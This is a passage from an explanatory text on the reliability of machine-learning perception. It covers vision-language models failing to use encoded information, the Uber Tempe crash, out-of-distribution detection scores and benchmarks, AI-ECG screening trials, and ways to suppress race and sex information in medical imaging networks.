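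Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied this gap on six visual tasks. One shows a marked point on an object and asks which of four points in another picture corresponds to it. A program can answer by choosing the point whose encoder numbers are most similar to those of the original. This kind of direct readout did well, but the complete models often did no better than chance. The researchers tested three explanations:

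- **The information fades on its way through the model.** Probes at every layer did about as well as on the encoder alone, so this was not the main cause.
- **The wording of the question is at fault.** Training a short addition to the prompt helped a little, and longer additions gave hardly any further improvement.
- **The language model doesn't use the information.** Further training of the language model improved the answers more than further training of the encoder or the projector did. It also reduced a habit of favouring certain answer options.

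The third explanation fits best for these open models. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests one reason is that models name what is in a picture and then compare the names. The models did much better on things with names than on things without them, although probes found enough visual information in both cases. This might also explain the crossings, since there is no word for the exact path of a line.

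*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects builds up through the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply, so it may fade on some tasks after all. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) deliberately weakened the image features and found that the language model could largely compensate, so the language model is not always the weak part.

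Sometimes a model describes a picture correctly but fails at a later step. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to write down the connections in a drawing before answering questions about it, such as how many routes lead from one corner of a grid to the opposite one without visiting any point twice. The model described the drawing perfectly in 115 of the 144 cases it got wrong. In the other 29, its description contained errors, but it also answered incorrectly when given the connections as text.

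Once the model could write code, its main difficulty shifted from counting to reading large grids. A single reading missed 2.8% of horizontal connections and 0.8% of vertical ones. Repeating the same reading didn't help much, because the model tended to miss the same lines again. Two upright readings, with close-up checks wherever they disagreed, described 57 of 96 large grids perfectly. When Liu rotated the image for the second reading, the number rose to 86. An auditor who asks a model the same question twice about the same image may therefore mistake a consistent error for a reliable answer.

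For the letting agency, a difference between what the model encodes and what it answers has different consequences for each entry on the list. If the model encodes scorch marks but leaves them out of its answer, the tenant is no safer than if it had missed them. If it encodes the location of a flat but answers with the wrong town, a tenant in hiding is safe only until someone trains the language model further or attaches a probe.

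## Handling objects outside the trained categories

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car's software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

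The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists how the classification changed. The letting agency's model can describe a picture in any words, but the car's software could only call an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
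|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

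Whenever the category changed, the software dropped the object's earlier positions and predicted its path from scratch. It generally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, and it treated anything in the "other" category as standing still. It was not designed to assign people the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from the woman's speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

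The early detection left enough time to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, with another limit on how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a stop from the car's speed of almost 45 miles per hour takes about 42 metres, so braking had to begin a little over two seconds before the car reached the pedestrian. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for another second because Uber was worried about false alarms.

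The classification was one of several failures. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software drove. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

### Registering an object and naming it

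Registering an object means establishing that something is there and where it is, while categorising it means choosing a label. Uber's software registered the woman in good time but kept changing her label. Two positions a second apart show which way an object is moving, whatever it is, but the software was designed to discard the earlier positions each time the label changed.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changes, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and stopped the car in time. Because the new version also classified her correctly, the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the positions would have helped on its own.

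The software had categories for both pedestrians and bicycles, so the woman with the bicycle was an awkward combination of familiar things. A loose horse would have had no correct label except "other". That category is useful only if the rest of the system responds to it sensibly, and on a road it is dangerous to assume that unknown objects stand still.

### Three scores for unfamiliar inputs

Many systems don't have an "other" category. If someone drops an oven glove on the bakery's belt, the network still has to classify it as burnt or not burnt. The glove is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input the training data did not contain. A new camera or oven is a different problem, because the objects on the belt are still loaves. Most methods for flagging out-of-distribution inputs leave the network unchanged and calculate a score from the values it computes.

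The simplest score is the network's highest probability. A classifier first computes one output f for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the outputs into probabilities:

probability of category i = e^(f_i) / Σ e^(f_j)

If the highest probability is low, the system flags the input. But softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs, so it ignores their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level:

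energy = −log Σ e^(f_j)

The part after the minus sign is called the log-sum-exp. It is close to the largest output when that output is well above the others. Two inputs to a network with three categories show the difference:

| Outputs | Highest probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 4.07 | −4.07 |
| 1, −2, −3 | 0.936 | 1.07 | −1.07 |

Each output in the second row is 3 lower than the one above it, so the probabilities are identical. But the second input has higher energy, which counts as a sign that it is unfamiliar. The idea is that a glove provides little evidence for any category, even if it provides slightly more for one than for the others. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a highest probability of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

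"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. However, the usual training loss doesn't directly determine the energy, because it depends only on the class probabilities. Adding 3 to every output (before conversion to probabilities) lowers the energy by 3 but leaves the loss unchanged. Whether familiar inputs end up with lower energy may depend on the network's design and the details of its training.

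The third approach measures distance in the representation. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes two common versions. One uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example. The other, the Mahalanobis distance, is measured from the average of the nearest category and adjusted for how much familiar inputs normally vary in each direction. Suppose loaves typically vary by 2 in the first number of a representation and by 0.5 in the second, and the two vary independently. An input that differs from the average by 2 in only the first number has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1. An input that differs by 2 in only the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16, a much stronger sign that it falls outside the trained categories.

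### How many get through

To compare these scores, researchers usually set the cutoff so that the system accepts 95% of familiar images. The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar images that the system also accepts, so lower is better. If a score is unrelated to familiarity, the system accepts 95% of both kinds, which means chance performance is 95% rather than 50%.

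*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is a standard benchmark for such tests. Researchers distinguish "far" images, such as textures, from "near" ones, which resemble the training categories. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives these average FPR@95 values for two networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories:

| Score | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | ViT-B/16, far | ViT-B/16, near |
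|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 51% | 66% | 52% | 82% |
| Energy | 38% | 69% | 85% | 93% |
| Nearest neighbour | 34% | 71% | 32% | 70% |
| Mahalanobis | 63% | 85% | 30% | 66% |

Energy beats the highest probability on far images with ResNet-50, but it is nearly useless on near ones with ViT-B/16. The Mahalanobis distance goes from worst with ResNet-50 to best with ViT-B/16. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) likewise reports that energy did better than the highest probability on two networks and worse on a third. A good result on one network is therefore weak evidence about another, and anyone who installs such a score needs to test it on their own system.

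The choice of unfamiliar images matters even more. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tried 21 scores on one strong network and reported the best-performing score for each set of images. The FPR@95 was 1.2% on a set of plants, 16.9% on the hand-checked NINCO set, and 65.0% on their own new set.

The new set consists of 655 mislabeled images from ImageNet's validation set. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The researchers started from 2,597 images that an earlier project had failed to assign to any of the 1,000 categories, and kept those for which their annotators agreed on a specific category outside the list. These images are harder than most objects a system will meet, because people had once accepted them as examples of an ImageNet category. The other figures are too optimistic because they use the best of 21 scores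 for each kind of unfamiliar object, and nobody can make that choice before the object appears.

A detector with a good FPR@95 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 items a day pass the bakery's camera and 10 of them are not loaves. With an FPR@95 of 17%, the system flags about 8 of the 10. It also flags 5% of the loaves, or about 500, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct.

### Likely and familiar

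A more direct approach might be to train a generative model, which learns how probable an image is, and flag the improbable ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that this can fail badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. The models seemed to capture simple pixel statistics rather than what the pictures showed.

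A biased coin shows how a foreign input can be more likely than a familiar one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet anyone who got 100 heads would suspect that someone had swapped the coin.

A more accurate model of familiar inputs doesn't necessarily solve the problem of detecting foreign ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign ones follow a curve of the same width around 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally unlikely. If the standard deviation is 1, it accepts about 48% of foreign inputs when set to accept 95% of familiar ones, a measure called FPR@95. Flagging only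 high values lowers this to 36%, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the foreign inputs lie.

### What familiar examples can teach

The difficulty in that example is general. Photographs of loaves, however many, can't show whether gloves or rolls will turn up on the belt. A detector that accepts anything vaguely like a loaf would reject the gloves but mistake the rolls for loaves. A stricter one would catch the rolls but also reject odd-looking loaves, with no benefit if only gloves ever appear.

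*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), which extends results from 2022, studies mathematically when an algorithm trained on familiar data can get as close as we like to the best possible detector of unfamiliar objects. The paper gives a condition that must hold for this to be possible and proves that no algorithm can do it in several settings. It also notes that some assumptions behind these impossibility proofs may not hold in practice.

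Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard. This standard allows the amount of training data needed to depend on the case, rather than requiring one amount that is enough for every case under consideration. The result is encouraging in theory, but less so for an engineer who has to decide when to stop collecting data without knowing which case applies.

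### Answers to a different question

Li and colleagues object to the common scores themselves because none of them measures whether an input comes from outside the training data. The highest probability and the energy measure how strongly a network's outputs favour its known labels, and distance measures whether the representation is unusual. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats.

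Scores meant to detect objects outside the trained categories can flag familiar images as foreign and miss foreign ones. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects are familiar but make networks uncertain, and the scores could barely distinguish them from foreign images, with AUCs of around 0.6. In another test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of only 0.537, because the network had learned little that would separate dogs from cats.

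Adding an "anything else" category helps only if its training examples resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It handled bottles and cans well but not hamsters, which are more like porcupines.

They also trained a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign images to estimate the best that any score based on the representation could do. They call this classifier's mistakes irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear probe can fail even when the representation contains the needed information. Their argument that the scores give too much weight to irrelevant directions is better supported. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the Mahalanobis AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the useful directions for one set of foreign images were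 often wrong for another.

The objection is correct about what the scores measure, but a score can be useful without measuring exactly what we want to know. A network trained on 1,000 categories has learned features that distinguish most plants from all of those categories, which is why the FPR@95 is 1.2%. The scores are least reliable when a foreign object closely resembles a trained category, which is also when people are most likely to overlook the mistake. They also don't protect against someone who deliberately alters an image to get it accepted.

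### Supplying the missing names

Models that match images with text offer another method. The user lists the familiar categories and adds names of things that might turn up by mistake. The system then calculates

familiarity = similarity to familiar names / similarity to all names

and flags an image if the result is low. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this with eight models on their difficult set. With extra names from a general dictionary, the average FPR@95 was 74.6%. When a language model suggested 20 close relatives of each ImageNet category, it fell to 58.6%. When the researchers supplied the 522 correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it fell to 13.8%.

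The models therefore encoded most of the information needed to reject these images, and the main obstacle was knowing which names to try. The last figure is a best case because a real user wouldn't know the right names in advance. Without them, the method has the same weakness as the others. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which proposes a better way of choosing the extra names, reports an FPR@95 of 18% on textures but 61% on NINCO.

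### Detectors that take names

Open-vocabulary detectors apply the same idea to finding objects. They compare each region of the picture with names that the user types, whereas an ordinary detector draws boxes only around objects from a fixed list. The bakery could therefore add "oven glove" without retraining the detector.

The usual measure of a detector is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores higher when it finds the objects in each category, places the boxes accurately and doesn't report objects that aren't there. *Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Object Detection through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language Alignment* (2026) describes a common test in which researchers train a detector with boxes for 48 categories and then also test it on 17 others. Other tests use a whole collection that was not used in training. According to *OV-DEIM* (2026), the COCO collection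 has 80 mostly common categories, while LVIS has 1,203.

| Detector | Test | AP |
|---|---|---|
| VL-DINO | COCO | 50.0 |
| VL-DINO | LVIS | 38.1 |
| YOLOE-26x | LVIS, smaller test set | 40.6 |
| VL-SAM-v3 | LVIS, smaller test set | 53.4 |
| VL-SAM-v3, without a list of names | LVIS, smaller test set | 44.8 |
| FocusOVD | COCO | 37.0 |
| FocusOVD | Objects365 | 13.8 |

The figures come from the developers' own papers, *VL-DINO* (2026), *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), *VL-SAM-v3* (2026) and *FocusOVD* (2026). They show progress on rare objects. *VL-SAM-v3*, for example, reports that AP improved from 45.1 to 50.9 on the rare categories of LVIS's smaller test set.

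FocusOVD's AP on Objects365 was little more than a third of its AP on COCO. COCO was an easy test of how well it handles new material, because it was trained on LVIS, which uses the same photographs. Objects365 has different photographs and more categories. The larger number of categories may explain some of the drop, but a user with unusual objects should expect results closer to the lower figure.

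These tests also provide little evidence about objects that nobody would think to name. The detector normally receives the full list of categories, and its training data may include many pictures of them. When VL-SAM-v3 had to generate the names itself, its AP fell by 8.6 points, and even then the objects were ones that LVIS's annotators could name. Open-vocabulary detection makes it much easier to add an object to the list, but a person or a system still has to suggest it.

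In Tempe, such a detector could have had "person pushing a bicycle" on its list of categories. It might still have switched between that label, "person" and "bicycle" as the car approached, and Uber's software would have dropped the woman's earlier positions each time the label changed.

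## Deciding whether to rely on a detection or suppress it

Uber decided how far to rely on a detection when it delayed its software's braking. Anyone who discovers an unplanned detection has to make a similar decision. Doctors may want to rely on a network's ability to detect a weak heart from a cheap test, but they may want to suppress a network's sensitivity to race if its mistakes depend on the patient's race.

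### Accuracy or explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors can rely on a system they can't explain if tests have shown that it is accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and no one is yet certain how lithium steadies moods. London adds that plausible theories have often misled medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such beats seemed to lead to sudden death. A large randomised trial then found that two of these drugs suppressed the beats but increased deaths.

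Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend a similar position, computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if it comes from a process that is right most of the time. Evidence of that reliability can come from checking the program against known results, testing whether small changes disrupt it, its record of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations don't remove the need for trust, because a doctor who uses a second program to explain the first then has to trust the second. But they don't think a reliable output is enough to decide how to treat a patient, because that also depends on what the patient values.

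The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) opposes relying on black boxes for serious decisions, even when explanations are added to them. If an explanation matches a network's behaviour for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%. She wants models that people can follow from input to output, and argues that these are often just as accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

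The best reply to Rudin is that unplanned detections often lack such quantities. Networks predict sex from retinal photographs much more accurately than Yamashita and colleagues' measurements do, so requiring the measurements would sacrifice much of that accuracy, at least until someone finds better measurements.

The best reply to London is that a network is less like a drug than he suggests. Aspirin is the same compound in every hospital, but a network's input changes with the machine, its configuration and the patients. A network's accuracy is measured in a particular setting, and knowing what the network responds to helps predict which other settings will cause problems. London accepts part of this, since he wants to limit each system to the tasks it has been tested for.

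Whether to rely on a detection depends largely on how soon somebody can check it. If an ultrasound scan confirms or rejects each alarm within weeks, doctors will notice when the alarms stop being accurate. If mistakes take ten years to appear, they won't, so an explanation matters much more.

### Reading a weak heart from an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it mainly to examine the heart's rhythm and look for damage. They normally need an ultrasound scan to find out how strongly the heart pumps. The scan gives the ejection fraction, which is the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low ejection fraction is treatable but often causes no symptoms at first.

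Zachi Attia and colleagues (2019) at the Mayo Clinic trained a network on paired ECGs and heart ultrasounds from 44,959 patients. On ECGs from 52,870 other patients, it detected an ejection fraction of 35% or less with an AUC of 0.93. Among patients with normal ultrasounds, those the network flagged were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been early warnings.

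This result came from existing records, so it showed that ECGs contain the information, but not that doctors who received it would find more weak hearts. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports EAGLE, a randomised trial that tested this. The researchers assigned 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, either to receive the network's results or to work as usual. After 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in the first group and 1.6% in the second. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* puts the difference at five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients screened.

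*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that after a positive result, doctors received an email suggesting an ultrasound. The report they received with it briefly described the algorithm and gave a phone number for questions. The alerts led to more diagnoses even though nobody could fully explain how the network reads an ejection fraction from an ECG, which supports London's view.

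Three later trials tested related systems:

| Trial | Setting | New diagnoses with AI | New diagnoses with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, 2021 | Primary care in the US | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Nigeria, 2024 | Pregnant women and new mothers | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Taiwan, 2025 | Hospital patients outside cardiology | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| TRICORDER, 2026 | General practices in the UK | 0.19% | 0.23% |

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Taiwanese trial of 13,631 patients. Its alerts seem to have helped in a different way from those in EAGLE. Among EAGLE patients with a positive result, doctors scanned 49.6% in the AI group and 38.1% in the control group, and diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 19.5% and 14.5%. If every diagnosis followed a scan, about 39% of scans in the AI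 group and 38% in the control group found a low ejection fraction, so doctors in the AI group found more cases mainly by scanning more patients.

In Taiwan, doctors scanned slightly fewer of the high-risk patients in the AI group (231 of 629, compared with 248 of 583 in the control group), but 34.2% of those scans showed a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% in the control group. The alert can't have helped doctors choose which high-risk patients to scan, because it flagged all of them. Heart specialists may have made the difference, since they saw 29.3% of these patients in the AI group and 23.5% in the control group, although Tsai and colleagues decided to examine this only after looking at the data.

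The Nigerian result is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* attributes a doubling of detection to an AI stethoscope. But the trial's protocol required an ultrasound for every woman in the AI group, and doctors who scan more women will find more weak hearts with or without AI.

Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled EAGLE and the trials from Nigeria and Taiwan in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. They found that AI raised the rate of new diagnoses by 36%, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high in the text, but in their table they rate it as low, partly because doctors knew which group their patients were in and partly because the trials differed in what they measured. The lower rating seems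 more accurate.

### A trial in which detection didn't improve

The TRICORDER trial tested a stethoscope that also records a simple ECG and uses AI to look for three heart conditions. As Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, researchers assigned 96 British practices, with 701,933 registered patients, to use the device, and 109 practices, with 851,242 patients, to routine care. The device did not significantly increase the detection of heart failure. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* gives 1,342 new cases in the AI group and 1,984 in the routine-care group. The percentages in the table are these counts divided by the number of registered patients in each group, without adjusting for differences between the practices.

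The doctors performed nearly 13,000 examinations with the device, enough for fewer than 2% of the patients in their practices, so even a perfect detector would have had little effect on the total. One of the trial's leaders explains in NIHR Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* that some practices used it less over time because it added steps and didn't fit well with their record systems. Patients examined with the device had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure, but doctors may have used it on patients they already suspected of having heart failure.

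None of this shows that patients live longer. In the Taiwanese trial, 4.3% of the AI group and 4.5% of the control group died within 30 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review, notes that neither this trial nor EAGLE was designed to show a survival benefit. The evidence is good enough to use an ECG network to help choose whom to scan, provided doctors will act on its results.

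### How many alarms are true

Most of an accurate detector's alarms can be false when what it looks for is rare, as with the few foreign objects on the bakery's belt. Suppose 2% of 10,000 people have a weak heart. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it raises an alarm for 90% of them, and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly clears 90% of everyone else:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
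| Weak heart | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Healthy heart | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms are true, or about 16%. The general formula is

share of true alarms = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

An alarm still raises the chance of a weak heart from 2% to 16%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. If 10% of the people had a weak heart, half of the same detector's alarms would be true.

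Because the share of alarms that are true depends on prevalence, it is risky to apply results from one group of patients to another. A study in Kenya, announced by UT Southwestern (2026), used AI to screen the ECGs of nearly 6,000 patients. ICT&health's *AI-ECG kan risico op hartfalen in een vroeg stadium opsporen* reports a sensitivity of 95.6% and a specificity of 79.4% in the 1,444 who also had an ultrasound. The article's figures are consistent with 14.1% of these patients having a weak heart, in which case about 43% of the alarms were true. In a group where 2% had a weak heart, only 9% of alarms would be true at the same sensitivity and specificity.

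Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If B is the benefit of a true alarm and H the harm of a false one, acting on alarms does more good than harm when

share of true alarms > H / (H + B)

If finding a weak heart is worth 20 times the trouble of a needless ultrasound, alarms are worth acting on when more than 1 in 21 (about 5%) are true. If each alarm led straight to an operation, and a needless operation did half as much harm as a necessary one did good, more than a third of the alarms would have to be true.

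### Findings outside the intended use

Regulators judge a medical device by its intended use, which covers the job it is sold to do and the patients it is for, so approval doesn't extend to everything its network can detect. In the United States, intended use depends on the intentions of those legally responsible for the device's labelling, as shown by evidence such as the label, the advertising and the design. European law uses the term "intended purpose" and bases it on the manufacturer's own label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation.

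The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared ECG software to help screen for a low ejection fraction in adults at risk of heart failure. Carter, Johnson and Strom (*Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, 2026) set out to test a complete program for this purpose on the records of 16,000 patients from four American sites. Such a test covers only the ejection fraction, but ECG networks can also predict a patient's age and sex, and any new finding of that kind would need its own evidence.

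A manufacturer that wants to advertise a new finding usually needs new permission. An American doctor can generally use a cleared device for another purpose, but without the regulator's assurance that it works for that purpose. In Europe, anyone who changes the purpose of a device already on the market may have to take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The safest response to a finding outside the intended use is to order an established test for it. For example, if a program cleared for pneumonia seems to pick up heart failure, the doctor can order an ultrasound.

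A device's intended use limits what its manufacturer may claim, but its network can still encode information beyond that use. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the FDA did not require external validation of clinical AI and relied on the manufacturer's own assessment. Hospitals therefore have to do some of the testing themselves.

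### Methods of suppression

An engineer who wants to suppress a detection can change the system at four points:

| Method | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The image the network receives | May also remove signs of disease |
| Balancing the data | How much each group of patients counts in training | Works only for attributes somebody has recorded |
| Removing the information | The network's representation | A more powerful probe may still find it |
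| Adjusting the threshold | The score at which the system raises an alarm | Leaves the representation unchanged |

Engineers can balance training data by group size or by disease rate. Suppose a hospital trains a network on 1,000 patients from each of two racial groups, but 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease. Race still helps to predict disease, so training still favours features correlated with race. To stop race from predicting disease in the training data, the engineer also has to give both groups the same disease rate, as Zech and colleagues did with their two hospitals.

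One way to remove information is to train a second network to predict race from the first network's representation, and to reward the first for making this harder. A simpler way is to find the direction v in the representation that best predicts race, scale it to length 1, and subtract whatever lies along it:

r′ = r − (r · v)v

Suppose the representation is two numbers, and the disease can be read from r₁ alone. If v is (0, 1), the subtraction sets r₂ to zero and leaves the disease information intact. But if v is (0.6, 0.8), only the value of 0.8r₁ − 0.6r₂ remains, so the disease score can't use r₁ without mixing in r₂, which has nothing to do with the disease. Suppression therefore reduces accuracy when the attribute and the disease share directions.

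Suppression also reduces accuracy when the attribute has a real connection with the disease. Sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer, so a program that ignored it would make worse predictions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network should then depend on the attribute only as much as its causal effect on the disease justifies. This is sensible, but hard to apply to race, which may affect health through income or access to care, in ways that differ between places and change over time.

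### Corrections that work in one hospital

To test how well suppression works, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR images, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. For each network, they measured the fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups of patients in how often the network missed disease.

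With ordinary training, the gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five reported examples. These correlations suggest, but don't prove, that the networks used the attributes as shortcuts. Age affects both the body and the risk of disease, so a network that is good at finding disease might encode age strongly and have a large gap between age groups without using age as a shortcut.

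The corrections worked well on new patients from the same hospital. Networks trained normally to detect an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Methods that gave more weight to the worst-served group, or removed age information from the representation, could close this gap while keeping the overall AUC similar.

These corrections had other drawbacks. A network is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of disease actually have it. When disease rates differ between groups, an imperfect network generally can't both be calibrated for each group and have equal error rates across groups. In one task, recognising X-rays without any disease, fairer networks had larger differences in calibration between groups.

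The networks remained accurate at other hospitals, but their fairness often didn't carry over. Yang and colleagues compared fairness at the original hospital and elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and attribute. In five, networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. One network trained on CheXpert wrongly labeled sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men.

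A hospital that picks the network with the smallest gap on the developer's data might therefore find a larger gap among its own patients. Picking the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps at other hospitals on average, and the methods that removed information did best. In Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, however, the researchers describe these methods as only slightly fairer on new patients and advise hospitals to test any outside model on their own data.

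### Cropping and masking X-rays

Sutariya and Petersen tested whether preparing the images differently could reduce what a disease network encodes about race. Cropping trims an X-ray to a box around the lungs, and masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. A third method, CLAHE, adjusts the contrast in small tiles across the image. They trained the networks on MIMIC-CXR and used CheXpert only for testing, with these AUCs:

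| Method | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

In CheXpert, cropping removed about a quarter of the above-chance performance on race and hardly affected disease detection. Masking removed nearly half but made the network clearly worse at detecting disease. Black borders may disturb a network, and some signs of disease may lie outside the mask.

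Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can effectively reduce racial shortcut learning, but their evidence is weak. On MIMIC-CXR, cropping did not reduce the encoding of race at all. They used CheXpert only for testing, so they must have trained the race probe on MIMIC-CXR. The probe's lower score on CheXpert after cropping may mean only that it transferred less well, not that the representation contained less information about race. Training a new probe on CheXpert would settle this.

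Weaker encoding of race did not reliably make results more equal either. Masking reduced the race AUC most, but the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups in CheXpert stayed about the same (0.079, compared with 0.078 without any change). With CLAHE, race was as easy to read as before, but the difference fell to 0.071. Cropping reduced the difference to 0.068 in CheXpert but slightly increased it in MIMIC-CXR. Cropping is easy and seems to do little harm, so it is worth trying, but a hospital shouldn't assume that cropping has made the diagnoses fairer.

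### One threshold for every group

Groups can have different error rates even when a network ranks the patients in each group equally well. Suppose the scores of healthy patients in group A follow a bell curve around 0 and those of sick patients a curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, every score is 0.5 higher. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups, but a shared threshold of 1.2 gives very different results:

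| Group | Threshold | False alarms among healthy patients | Sick patients detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 12% | 79% |
| B | 1.2 | 24% | 90% |
| B | 1.7 | 12% | 79% |

Raising group B's threshold to 1.7 makes the rates equal without retraining the network. But the network then misses more of group B's sick patients, so the change doesn't make it better for that group.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested how often real differences follow this pattern. They trained simple classifiers on the representations from public image encoders and gave each classifier one threshold for all patients. For chest X-rays, they trained 117 classifiers covering nine encoders and 13 findings.

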